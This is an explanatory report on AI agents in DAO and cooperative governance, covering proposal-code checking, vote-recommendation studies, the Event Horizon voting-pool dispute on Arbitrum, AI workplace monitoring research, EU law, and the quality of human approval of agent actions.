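*X23.ai*, a post on the Arbitrum forum, described two planned features of x23.ai, a tool that gathered governance news for DAOs. One would let readers follow a proposal from the first discussion to the on-chain vote, which would help anyone who had read only an early draft. The other would profile how and why each delegate votes. Delegates' votes are on record, but an agent can only guess at their reasons unless they have published them. Summaries can also give some members' views less space than others'.

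### Checking the code and drafting it

The code in an executable proposal lists which programs on the blockchain to call and what values to send them, such as a recipient and an amount. Members usually read the English description instead, but the blockchain runs the code. If the description lists a $12,000 payment to an auditor and the code sends $120,000, the auditor gets $120,000.

A DAO proposal's description can leave out changes that its code would make. To find them, ordinary software can translate the code into readable form and run it on a copy of the blockchain, which shows the balances and permissions that would change. A language model can then compare those changes with the description and list any that are missing. The software produces the same result every time, so the model's judgement affects only the comparison.

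Code can match its description and still contain a flaw that lets a thief empty the treasury. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tools that look for such flaws. One, GPTScan, uses a language model to match code against known types of flaw, then checks each match with conventional analysis. More than 90% of its warnings about token contracts were correct, and it found nine flaws that human auditors had missed. But the 90% figure doesn't measure how many flaws GPTScan missed, so members can't take a scan without warnings as proof that the code is safe.

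After a vote, an agent could also check that the code did what members had approved. Shen and colleagues sampled 855 crypto projects involving AI and found none that reported doing this in production.

Drafting goes in the other direction, from English to code. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process. The first stage turns a plain request into constraints, which are conditions that must hold after the code has run. The second finds transactions that meet them.

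Suppose the cooperative kept its treasury on a blockchain and a member asked an agent to "pay the auditor $12,000 when the report is out". The agent might set constraints requiring the auditor to end up with $12,000 more and the treasury with $12,000 less. Code that also changed who controls the treasury would satisfy these constraints, because they don't require everything else to stay the same. They also omit the condition that the report be out. A blockchain can't determine by itself whether a report has come out, so somebody has to supply that fact.

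Errors in outside information can be expensive. Moonwell, a lending service, lost $1.78 million because someone misconfigured its oracle, the component that supplies outside data such as prices. Xia and colleagues note that a related code change listed an AI tool as co-author. Moonwell did not blame AI-written code in its own report, so the case is better evidence of the cost of configuration errors than of any danger specific to AI.

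A person or a different model should check any code that an agent drafts. A model that misunderstood the request while drafting would probably misunderstand it again while checking.

### Recommending a vote

DAO-AI, a system built by Capponi and colleagues, is mainly meant to recommend votes. It runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. For each past proposal, it gathered the text, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes over time, and changes in the token's price and in the money deposited with the project. It then had to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth and explain why.

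DAO-AI's choice matched the DAO's final decision in 92.5% of cases. People who had voted on at least five proposals matched it 76.6% of the time on average. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

That conclusion looks weaker when DAO-AI is compared with much simpler programs. Most of these votes were lopsided, and in the median proposal the winning option had 99% of the voting power. Capponi and colleagues don't state a pass rate, but they label 2,913 of the 3,382 proposals in their main test (86%) as "change = yes". It is unclear whether this label describes what a proposal asked for or what the DAO decided. The second seems more likely, because DAO-AI matched 99% of the two-option votes labelled yes but only 64% of those labelled no, which is the pattern expected from a voter inclined to approve proposals. If so, a program that approved every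 proposal without reading it would match about 86% of the outcomes.

DAO-AI still does better than that program. If a is the agent's accuracy and b is the simple program's, the share of the simple program's mistakes that the agent avoids is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

Here that is (0.925 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or about 46%. Avoiding nearly half the mistakes is a real improvement, but the headline figure makes it look much larger.

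A simple program that copied the leading option at the close of voting would also beat DAO-AI in the main test, matching the outcome almost every time. DAO-AI could see the votes up to the final stage, but its instructions told it to use the tally as only one piece of information. When it had to choose at the start, without the debate or the tally, it still matched 91.7% of outcomes. Some of those matches could come from memorization, if the model's training data included older results.

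A recommendation matters most when the vote is close. In 156 cases, the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, and DAO-AI matched the outcome in only 54.2% of them. In the 118 of these with two options, it matched 58.1%, but with so few cases, random guessing could produce the same result.

How DAO-AI compares with people depends on the measure. On one that accounts for voting power, people averaged 90.8% and DAO-AI 91.2%. People also weren't trying to predict the result, so a member who votes against a popular proposal hasn't made an error.

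Matching past decisions doesn't show that the decisions were good. Capponi and colleagues checked whether the token's price rose afterwards. For two-option proposals labelled "change = yes", it rose about 46% of the time, both after the choices DAO-AI backed and after the choices the DAOs made. The two rates could not have differed much, because the agent and the DAOs nearly always chose the same option.

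### Predicting the majority and representing a member

Even a perfect forecast of the majority would be a poor way to vote on someone's behalf. Suppose 20 of the cooperative's 30 members always want to spend a surplus on the product and the other ten always want to save it. An agent that predicts "spend" is right every time. If all 30 members let it vote for them, the result changes from 20 to 10 to 30 to 0. The decision is the same, but the agent has voted against the wishes of ten members, and nobody reading the record would know that a compromise might be worth discussing.

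A member who usually agrees with the majority might not notice that her agent always votes with it. If she sided with the majority in 45 of 50 votes, the agent would match her 90% of the time, but it would be wrong in all five votes where she disagreed, which is when she most needs a vote of her own.

Because token holdings decide the winner, an agent that learned to predict outcomes would tend to follow the largest holders. DAO-AI didn't do this in close votes, where on average 66.8% of voters chose the same option as the agent but held only 45.3% of the voting power. Small holders might like this more than large holders, but neither group had told the agent what they wanted.

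In a better test of a personal voting agent, a member would vote first, without seeing the agent's choice, and researchers would then compare the two. The researchers should report separately how often the agent's choice matched the member's vote when the member disagreed with the majority.

### Scoring proposals, first with people and then without

Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, propose a more structured way to reach a recommendation. QOC stands for question, option and criteria. The question is usually whether to support a proposal, and the options are yes and no. Each option gets a score from 0 to 100 on each criterion, such as technical feasibility or financial sustainability, and each criterion has a weight. An option's total is

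S = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ

where w is a criterion's weight and e is the option's score on it. The option with the highest total wins.

Members can then see why a proposal failed, which a plain yes-or-no vote doesn't tell them. But the weights can decide the result before anyone has read the proposal. In this invented example, people agree on every score:

| | Financial sustainability | Benefit to members | Total with weights of 60% and 40% | Total with weights of 40% and 60% |
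|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| No | 70 | 40 | 58 | 52 |

The proposal fails with the first set of weights and passes with the second. An agent that suggested the weights would have as much influence as one that set the agenda.

Jansen and Verdot want DAOs to adopt the method in three stages:

1. Members score each proposal themselves, and software combines the scores according to voting power.
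2. AI agents do the scoring. The system identifies groups with a stake in the proposal, such as experts or affected users, and creates agents to represent them. Members see the combined recommendation and make the decision.
3. The agents' combined score becomes the decision, and nobody reviews it.

Jansen and Verdot argue that the third and last stage would be fast, unbiased, and useful where few people take part. But its decisions would depend heavily on how the agents describe each group. At the second stage, a member can still object that the agent for "affected users" has misunderstood them, while at the third the decision takes effect without anyone having to be consulted.

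In the first stage, the software may also exclude scores that are far from the average, to stop people from rigging the vote with extreme scores. This could backfire if an excluded score comes from the one member who has noticed a serious security flaw.

Jansen and Verdot tested AI scoring on 102 past PowerDAO decisions, 70 of which were approvals. They also calculated a penalty for each model, assuming that approving something the DAO had rejected is ten times as bad as rejecting something it had approved. The last two rows of the table show the same measures for programs that always give the same answer.

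| Scorer | Proposals approved | Matched the DAO | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 76 | 66.7% | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 54.9% | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 52.0% | 76 |
| Approve everything | 102 | 68.6% | 320 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 31.4% | 70 |

Approving every proposal would have matched more decisions than any of the three models did. Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5 may be preferable where wrong approvals are costly, since its errors had the lowest cost of the three. But rejecting every proposal would have had an even lower cost, even though a DAO that did this would never carry out any proposals.

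The models' judgments may still have been sound, because PowerDAO may have approved many weak proposals that GPT-5 was right to reject. To find out, someone would have to check how the approved projects turned out. Until then, the test gives a DAO little reason to move to the second stage and none to move to the third.

### A voting agent for each member

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants AI to help people govern without replacing them. In a February 2026 post, quoted in Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian. He wrote that it "leads to slop" (careless machine-made output) "when AI is weak" and would be disastrous once AI is strong. He sees a shortage of attention as the core weakness of DAOs and democracies. Shreves's *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments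 with AI in Governance* describes Buterin's alternative as a personal agent for each member that learns the member's preferences and votes accordingly.

The attention argument also counts against ordinary delegation. A delegate saves holders from reading proposals but votes the same way for every holder. A holder who agrees with the delegate about spending but not about security has to accept both positions, find another delegate or start reading again. A personal agent could vote according to the holder's views on each subject and ask when it wasn't sure. If a DAO held 100 votes a year and the agent could confidently handle 85, the holder would have 15 questions to answer.

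This design is more promising than an agent that predicts outcomes, because it at least tries to follow the member's preferences. It would still depend on how much the member had told it. An agent that has only a member's two forum posts about fees has almost nothing to go on when voting on a proposal about a security council. Preferences also change, and a member who stops reading proposals may no longer know enough to notice that the agent is out of date. That member is still answerable for the votes, and perhaps legally liable for what the DAO does as a result.

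If 1,000 personal agents run on the same model, they may also all misread a proposal in the same way, whereas 1,000 people would misread it in different ways and some of their errors would cancel out. A proposer could test different wordings on that model until one reliably got a yes.

### Event Horizon and the borrowed votes

The Arbitrum DAO has already decided how much power to give a group of voting agents. Event Horizon, a project that ran a shared voting pool, wanted to give small holders a bigger say. In its first draft, it asked for 5 million ARB, Arbitrum's token, with targets for participation. It then raised the request to 7 million ARB for a year in the on-chain version and added a grant of 200,000 ARB for the team. The DAO agreed in September 2024 and lent the 7 million ARB for voting only.

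Anyone could get a free Voter Pass and help decide how the pool voted. The pool cast all its votes together, which gave each participant a lot of influence. With 18 people taking part, each one's share was about 389,000 ARB.

Few people took part. Event Horizon (2024) reported about seven voters per proposal before the loan, an average of 15.2 by late October, and about 18 by early December. Shreves puts the target at 2,625 participants, although one delegate later complained that the DAO had never set clear goals.

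In the December update, Event Horizon raised the idea of AI agents that would vote according to each user's priorities, such as revenue or decentralisation. It suggested that 500 bots following their owners' wishes might represent the community better than 20 people voting by hand, even if the bots were imperfect. It said the idea was at an early stage and that it wanted to work out the details with the community.

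The agents soon outnumbered the human voters. Shreves reports 80 to 90 AI votes per proposal after the change. The delegate group SEEDgov counted 187 active agents, compared with 18 individual voters the previous December, and asked who controlled the agents.

In May 2025, L2BEAT, a research group that also votes in the DAO, asked members to reconsider the loan. By then the pool was the 19th-largest delegate. L2BEAT thought the move to AI agents was a good approach, but the DAO had lent the votes to bring in more people and had never approved the new purpose. Members could choose between three options:

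- **A:** accept the change and leave the 7 million ARB in place.
- **B:** accept the change but cut the loan to 100,000 ARB.
- **C:** end the scheme and return everything to the treasury.

L2BEAT supported B. It argued that 100,000 ARB was about what some other active delegates had, so participants would still have a meaningful vote. The pool would be unlikely to swing a decision alone, so people would also have less reason to try to capture it.

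Supporters of C thought B was too generous. They believed a project with a new purpose should apply again, and that letting this one continue would encourage others to change course without asking. One of them added that the pool only passed on other people's opinions, so there was little sense in leaving it any votes. Another delegate objected to AI replacing people in a DAO at all.

On the other side, a delegate who chose A would have preferred a loan of 500,000 or 1 million ARB, but neither amount was an option. This delegate argued that the DAO should lend more votes to participants who always use them. Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum and would soon vote on whether to lower it. Entropy Advisors supported reducing the loan but abstained because it wanted to wait a week, so that losing 7 million votes would not affect the quorum decision. FranklinDAO, a student group, voted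 for C but suggested lending the tokens to delegates who had voted in more than about 75% of recent decisions.

The quorum argument has some force, but agents that always vote can satisfy the rule without one more person having read the proposal.

Event Horizon supported the review and left the size of the loan to the other delegates. In its own pool, B received 189 votes, A received 25 and C received three. Because 187 agents were active, software probably cast many of the votes to shrink the pool.

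Option B won in June on a turnout of more than 3% of the votable tokens, and the DAO's transaction signers began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. Shreves writes that the loan expired around September 2025 and the community chose not to renew it, but nearly all of it had gone back to the treasury by then. The pool outlasted the loan, and Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) records 385 votes in an internal ballot on an Arbitrum council election that ended on 3 December.

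The critics had the better argument on consent. Event Horizon had discussed AI agents openly in an update, but it hadn't asked for approval to use them. Most of the debate did not address the separate question of whether the agents voted as their owners wanted. If they accurately represented thousands of small holders, they might have served the original aim better than 18 people did. Delegates couldn't tell whether they did, because there were 187 agents and no clear account of who ran them.

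Shreves recommends that DAOs specify human participation in the terms if they are paying for it, and set an end date so that members have to decide whether to continue. The cooperative could do the same in its mandate, and also require a new decision for any change in who or what casts the votes.

### Closures, and what remains

Several companies that made governance tools have closed since then. x23.ai, which covered 29 DAOs, shut down in September 2025. Shreves quotes the company saying it was moving to products with "clearer, repeatable value and healthier unit economics", which means it earned less from each customer than it spent serving them.

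The voting site Tally announced in March 2026 that it was closing. Its chief executive, Dennison Bertram, wrote in the announcement that selling governance tools to decentralised protocols could not yet support a venture-backed company. Tally had expected thousands of protocols with millions of active participants, but crypto's customers had mostly come for payments and speculation. The company also dropped a plan to sell a token, partly because it doubted it could keep its promises to buyers.

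Bertram gave another reason in an interview summarised in TodayOnChain's *'Gensler and Biden were just better for crypto,' says Tally CEO*. Crypto projects had worried about regulators under the previous US administration, but that threat had since faded. Shreves explains that DAOs had bought governance tools partly to reduce their legal risk.

The closures show that DAOs wouldn't pay enough for the tools, not that the tools didn't work. None of the reasons given concerns the quality of AI advice, and Tally was mainly a voting site. Closures still affect anyone who relies on such a service. Len, in *Tally Is Shutting Down*, offered to host an open-source version of Tally's interface so that DAOs could keep a familiar site without changing their contracts. That was possible because the votes were on a blockchain and the code was public. An organisation whose only task record sits inside a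 vendor's agent would find it harder to switch, so the cooperative should keep a copy it can use elsewhere.

Shreves notes that the surviving tools mostly don't depend on selling subscriptions to DAOs. An engineering firm built GovGPT, a governance assistant for the Optimism network, with a single grant and earns its income from other clients. NEAR, another blockchain network, pays for its governance body, House of Stake, by issuing new tokens equal to 0.5% of the supply each year.

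NEAR also has the most ambitious plan for AI delegates. Its roadmap starts with AI assistants, moves to AI delegates and ends with an AI chief executive. House of Stake was running by spring 2026. Shreves calls it a credible live experiment in introducing AI gradually, but reports no votes by AI delegates there.

AI delegates are rare elsewhere too. Of the 855 projects Shen and colleagues examined in September 2026, only ten described agents that take part in governance, such as Governatooorr, a voting delegate from the Autonolas project. These projects' tokens were worth $50 million, not counting one large general-purpose network whose description mentions the idea only loosely. The whole group's tokens were worth $15.46 billion.

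## From tracking tasks to scoring people

A facilitator agent can influence decisions about pay and roles as well as votes. The cooperative's task record names an owner for every task, so it shows how much each member has finished. Anyone with access can ask the agent who closed the fewest tasks in September and get an answer in seconds. A member might bring up task counts when the cooperative divides a bonus, or a Circle Lead might look at them before filling a role. In a DAO, delegates might check them before renewing a contributor's grant. The group would then be using its task record as a personnel record without anyone having proposed it.

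Amazon's warehouses do this kind of counting officially. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes each worker's "rate", the number of tasks they complete per hour, which managers can watch in real time. Warehouse tasks are fairly alike, but a software cooperative's tasks range from correcting a typo to rebuilding a database, so members learn much less from a count of them.

### How a count misranks people

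Suppose three members have these figures for one month:

| Member | Tasks closed | Hours worked | Colleagues' tasks unblocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 42 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 90 | 2 |
| Chloe | 5 | 40 | 12 |

A different person ranks first in each column. Ana corrected 14 small faults. Ben rebuilt the database behind the billing software, a job nobody else wanted. Chloe helped colleagues finish 12 tasks by answering questions and testing their work, but those tasks counted toward their totals. If the cooperative split a $2,100 bonus by tasks closed, Ana would get $1,400, Chloe $500 and Ben $200, although Ben worked more than twice as many hours as either of the others.

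Members would soon adapt. Ben could enter his next database job as 20 separate tasks, and Chloe could stop helping people and close more tasks of her own. Weighting tasks by difficulty would help Ben, but members who estimate the difficulty of their own tasks have a reason to exaggerate.

The count also repeats any mistakes in the record, such as tasks listed under the wrong owner. A member can easily correct a wrong name on a to-do list, but once pay depends on the count, the same error costs somebody money.

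### What monitoring does to people

Researchers use the term "electronic performance monitoring" for technology that observes, records and analyses how people work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. Monitored people reported more stress than unmonitored people, with a correlation of 0.19 across 21 samples (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Stress was higher when monitoring was used to appraise performance or to keep administrative or safety records, and when nobody had explained its purpose. No study had measured stress under monitoring meant purely to help people develop.

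This early version also linked monitoring to slightly better performance on assigned tasks, with a correlation of 0.11. But the published version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), used more samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, though it still found more stress.

In the early version, people's attitudes to their work were worse when they were monitored for appraisal, with a correlation of −0.20, but not when they were monitored for administrative or safety records. A facilitator agent's task record begins as an administrative one, so using it to set bonuses would turn it into monitoring for appraisal, the kind linked to worse attitudes.

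*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compares monitoring by AI with monitoring by people in four experiments. In the first, 107 people recalled one occasion of each. They remembered having less autonomy under AI (2.81 versus 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and a stronger wish to avoid, criticise or game the monitoring.

The next two experiments measured behaviour. Groups of students brainstormed ideas for a theme park on a video call while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched. The feed was really a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message saying it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on a second task.

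| | AI monitor | Human monitor |
|---|---|---|
| First group of 157: ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| First group of 157: criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Second group of 117: ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| Second group of 117: criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |

With the first group, the research assistant came and went and spoke the message aloud, while the feed stayed on and sent text. With the second group, both monitors stayed and sent text, and the gap was smaller but did not disappear. Students who thought AI was watching also felt they had less autonomy, which could explain their extra criticism but not their lower output.

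In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. When the employer analysed their calls to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person (2.49 versus 2.85). When the purpose was feedback to help them improve, the difference disappeared (3.18 versus 3.03). They were also less inclined to quit when the purpose was feedback, whether an algorithm or a person monitored them. But the job was imaginary, and in a real one, a promise to use the data only for feedback would lose its effect the first time somebody quoted the data in a discussion about pay.

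*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021), however, reports five experiments in which people accepted behaviour tracking more readily from technology alone than from humans, because they worried less about being judged. Schlund and Zitek attribute the conflicting findings to differences in purpose. People may like a smartwatch that counts their steps privately but dislike the same watch if an insurer uses the count to set their premium. If that is right, members' reactions to a facilitator agent will depend heavily on who else can see what it records.

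### When AI grades the work

An AI agent can also judge how good someone's work is. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%. Half knew that ChatGPT would grade them and half that a person would.

Those with the AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters versus 229) in less time, and they pasted in text nearly twice as often (20.1% of captions versus 10.4%). At equal length, both ChatGPT and human graders rated their captions lower, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. Without the adjustment for length, ChatGPT rated the captions written for a human higher, while the human graders rated those written for ChatGPT slightly higher. The experiment used GPT-4o in 2024, and people may behave differently towards a grader they think is more capable. Still, a cooperative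 that let its agent score progress updates should expect the updates to get longer without the work necessarily improving.

Schlund and Zitek's students complained about their monitor, but the workers in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) did not. In that study, 382 workers made iron pickaxes in the video game Minecraft over three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player. Beginners earned nothing, intermediate players 20 cents and advanced players 50 cents.

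| Manager | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI advice | 26 cents | No significant change |
| AI using rules about progress | 18 cents | No significant change |
| AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI rated only 1% of attempts as advanced, while human managers rated 46% and workers themselves rated 31% that highly. It paid about 40% less, yet workers thought it was as fair as a human manager and stayed as motivated. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating from a machine less personally. Workers did react to the harsher AI, perhaps because its cuts were deeper or its judgements seemed less reasonable.

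Members of a cooperative, unlike the workers, could talk to each other, compare their pay and notice that almost nobody got the top rating. But they would have to make that comparison, because a lack of complaints doesn't show that a score is fair.

Missing context may also affect how people respond. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) reports a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. The paper argues that whether workers comply or resist depends partly on "decontextualisation", which happens when a system separates data about someone's work from the circumstances that explain it. Ben's two closed tasks are an example.

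### The case for tracking

Without a record, members still judge each other, but from memory and impressions, which favour people who talk a lot in meetings. If one member accepts tasks and never does them, colleagues may do the work for months before anyone notices the pattern. Almog and colleagues cite a field experiment in call centres whose results fit a model of "rational cheaters", people who slack off when they expect nobody to check. *The Invisible Eye?* found that employees' calls were better when their work was assessed more often, but the study was observational, so the more frequent assessments may not be the cause.

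A record can also give people credit for work that others overlook. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) argues that DAOs reward simple actions such as holding tokens or submitting proposals, but miss most of the valuable work, including code reviews, support and thoughtful forum discussion. Chloe would look average if the cooperative's agent recorded only completed tasks, but if it also recorded who cleared each blocker, her colleagues could see how much they depended on her.

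They could see this without ranking anyone, and it may be the ranking that harms a cooperative. Microeconomic Insights' *Performance management and workplace culture* describes an experiment at a large US trucking firm that was introducing a teamwork and employee empowerment programme site by site. Showing drivers how they ranked against each other improved performance at sites the programme hadn't reached but worsened it at sites that had the programme. Holacracies and cooperatives are presumably more like the sites with the programme.

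### SourceCred and Coordinape

Some DAOs have openly turned records of contributions into pay. SourceCred is software that gathers activity from GitHub, from forums and from the chat service Discord, and gives each participant a score called Cred. The project then pays people according to their Cred. SourceCred's *How Cred Works* explains the calculation:

1. The software builds a network in which every contribution and every participant is a node. Links connect a forum post, for example, to its author and to the post it answers.
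2. The community chooses which contributions "mint" new Cred, such as each accepted code change or each like on a post.
3. Cred flows along the links until the amount entering each node equals the amount leaving it.

At every node, a fixed share of the Cred, α, returns to the source that mints it. The rest flows on to linked nodes according to the weight of each link. In symbols, node i's score is

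xᵢ = αTmᵢ + (1 − α) Σⱼ pⱼᵢxⱼ

where T is the total Cred at all the nodes, mᵢ is the share of new Cred minted at node i, and pⱼᵢ is the share of node j's onward flow that goes to node i. Suppose a post has 100 Cred, α is 0.2, and the community gives authorship twice the weight of a mention. Then 20 Cred returns to the source, about 53 goes to the author and about 27 to the person the post mentions.

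The community's choice of weights largely determines who gets paid. SourceCred advises against minting Cred for every post, since people would flood the forum, and suggests minting it for likes instead. But a participant in *Should GnosisDAO use Sourcecred to distribute GNO to active community members?* warned that likes "can quickly become a game of popularity". Work that leaves no trace online doesn't earn Cred automatically, so Chloe would earn it for answering a question on the forum but not on the phone. SourceCred's developers were building an editor to let communities manually add contributions like emotional support and organising meetings.

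Coordinape relies on colleagues' judgments rather than activity counts. *Costly Signalling in DAOs* (2024) describes it as a community vote on how to distribute wages. Usually, every member gets the same number of points to give to colleagues, and each person's share of the budget equals their share of the points. If the cooperative's 30 members gave out 100 points each and Chloe received 150, she would get 150/3,000, or 5%, of the budget. Colleagues can reward help that no software recorded, but they can also forget quiet people, and two friends can give each other all their points.

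Little evidence exists on how often people game these systems, and much of it comes from their promoters. A SourceCred team member writes in *1 Ways to Reward your Contributors (the last one will SHOCK you)* that the project distributed about $700,000 in roughly a year of using its own system, with no serious gaming. The team member also reports no gaming in a pilot that had paid out about $20,000 at MakerDAO, the DAO behind a lending system. According to *A Radicle Cred Instance*, SourceCred relied on the forum's existing trust levels to keep out spam and fake accounts. MakerDAO later ended its scheme, and critics complained that it had paid for low-effort posts that cluttered the forum. The scheme paid for forum activity, so those posters weren't necessarily cheating.

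Better evidence of deliberate manipulation comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers earn reputation points rather than money. In *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues studied 1,697 posts about such manipulation and identified four types of fraud, including voting rings whose members repeatedly upvote each other. A DAO that pays people based on their scores should expect similar fraud, since people do this even for points.

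*Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* suggests detecting groups that vouch for each other and discounting their votes. *MeritRank* (2022) proposes a reputation score that tolerates some fake identities. SourceCred relies on public code and data, which let members spot gaming and change the weights. The new weights also apply to past work, so the cheater's Cred disappears. Money already paid is not recovered, but SourceCred bases part of its payments on long-term Cred to limit the loss. Retroactive changes can also lower the scores of honest members who did what the old weights rewarded.

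### What EU law covers

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which carry extra duties. The list includes systems meant to monitor or evaluate people's performance at work, allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or make decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal. Organisations that use such a system must tell the workers beforehand and assign a competent person to oversee it.

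These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus*, but an amendment postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

The Act has no general exemption for cooperatives or DAOs. Classification depends on the system's purpose and whether the person has a work-related contract. An agent that ranks members by output probably falls within the category, but one that only lists tasks and their owners probably doesn't. A fixed formula like SourceCred's may not count as AI.

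The Platform Work Directive covers a narrower group. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). Its rules on software that manages people give workers the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Most of these rules also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

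The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász's article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Elsewhere, workers generally can't use the directive itself against a private platform until their country passes a law.

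The directive defines a digital labour platform as an organisation that provides a service at least partly online, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. The table applies both laws to some typical cases, assuming the work has a sufficient link to the EU.

| Person | AI Act, from December 2027 | Platform Work Directive, once in national law |
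|---|---|---|
| Employee of the cooperative whom an agent ranks | Probably covered | Probably not, since the cooperative mainly sells software |
| Freelancer with a DAO contract whom an agent scores | Probably covered | Probably not, if the work is for the DAO itself |
| Anonymous forum member who gets occasional rewards | Unclear, since there may be no contract | Probably not |
| Courier for a delivery app that its riders own | Covered if AI allocates work by behaviour or evaluates riders | Probably covered |

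Some DAO work is harder to classify. *Costly Signalling in DAOs* describes Dework, a marketplace where any DAO can list paid tasks and receive offers from people who want to do them. If such a site also organised the work and monitored it automatically, it would resemble a labour platform much more closely than a DAO that pays its own contributors does.

### Keeping the record about tasks

The cooperative can write the agent's mandate to allow questions about tasks ("What is blocking the invoice export?") but not about people ("Who is slowest?"). The mandate should also bar the agent from producing totals or rankings for individuals, even on request. Anyone who can download the record can still count the names in a spreadsheet, so it is more reliable to limit what the record contains, who can see it and how long it is kept. The retention periods below are only suggestions.

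| Information | Who sees it | How long the name stays |
|---|---|---|
| Open tasks and their owners | All members | Until the task closes |
| Closed tasks | All members, with the role instead of the person | 60 days, in case of questions |
| Reminders and replies | The people involved | Until the task closes |
| A member's own history | That member | As long as they want it |
| Time lost to blockers | All members, by circle | No names |

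Replacing a name with a role keeps the useful part of the history, since the next person who maintains the billing tools can see what the role did before. It protects people less well when only one person has ever filled the role. Deleting names also makes free-riding harder to prove a year later, but members can address it by asking about a particular overdue promise while the task is still open.

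Members need a way to correct entries before anyone relies on them. A community in *Experimenting with SourceCred* planned to post its reputation leaderboard every week so that members could point out missing contributions and inconsistencies. The cooperative could invite corrections without a leaderboard by having the agent send each member their own entries once a month. Besides its rule on automated decisions, EU data-protection law gives people the right to see and correct their data, and often to have it deleted.

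Blockchains are a poor place for this kind of history. When someone finishes a task on Dework, they automatically receive a permanent token that records the task, the DAO, the contributor and the reviewer. The token helps contributors prove their experience to another DAO, but its permanence is a problem for anyone who wants to correct an unfair entry or leave an old identity behind. Contributors should therefore be able to choose whether to receive one.

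If the cooperative does want to pay members differently, it should decide so openly and use a separate process, with the task record as one piece of evidence that the member can see and add to. Members' own accounts can supply much of the other evidence. *ADEMM* (2026) followed the efficiency of 27 software professionals at different organisations for four months without access to their code or planning meetings, relying mainly on what they reported. The researchers could change their questions as new issues came up, which a fixed count doesn't allow. People may overstate their work when money depends on it, so Ben's colleagues should also get to say whether the new database works.

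## Whether human approval is a real decision

The cooperative's mandate could require a person's approval before the facilitator agent sends or changes anything. A request might read "Update six tasks in client projects?", with buttons to approve or refuse. Somebody presses a button each time, so the log shows a human decision behind every change, but whether that person really decided depends on how the approval step works.

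| Part of the step | Approval in name only | Approval as a decision |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | "Update six tasks?" | Each change, with the messages behind it |
| Time | Seconds, between other jobs | Enough to open the messages |
| Independent knowledge | Only the agent's summary | The reviewer was at the meeting, or can ask someone who was |
| Cost of refusing | The reviewer must update the tasks by hand | The reviewer can drop or correct one change and keep the rest |
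| No answer | The change goes ahead | The change waits, and the agent asks someone else |

It is easy to overlook that reviewers need some knowledge of the meeting that doesn't come from the agent. A reviewer who has only the agent's summary can check that the tasks match it, but not that the summary is accurate. If the agent has recorded a colleague's guess as somebody's deadline, the reviewer will see nothing wrong with the request.

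### Forty requests a day

If the agent makes 40 requests a day and the reviewer spends three minutes on each, reviewing takes two hours a day, which few members would volunteer to do. At fifteen seconds each it takes ten minutes, but the reviewer barely has time to read each request, let alone the conversation behind it.

The number of errors that get through each day is

n × e × (1 − c)

where n is the number of requests, e is the share that are wrong and c is the share of wrong requests that the reviewer catches. If 5% are wrong and the reviewer catches half, that is 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1. One error passes every day, or about 250 in a working year, each with a person's approval attached.

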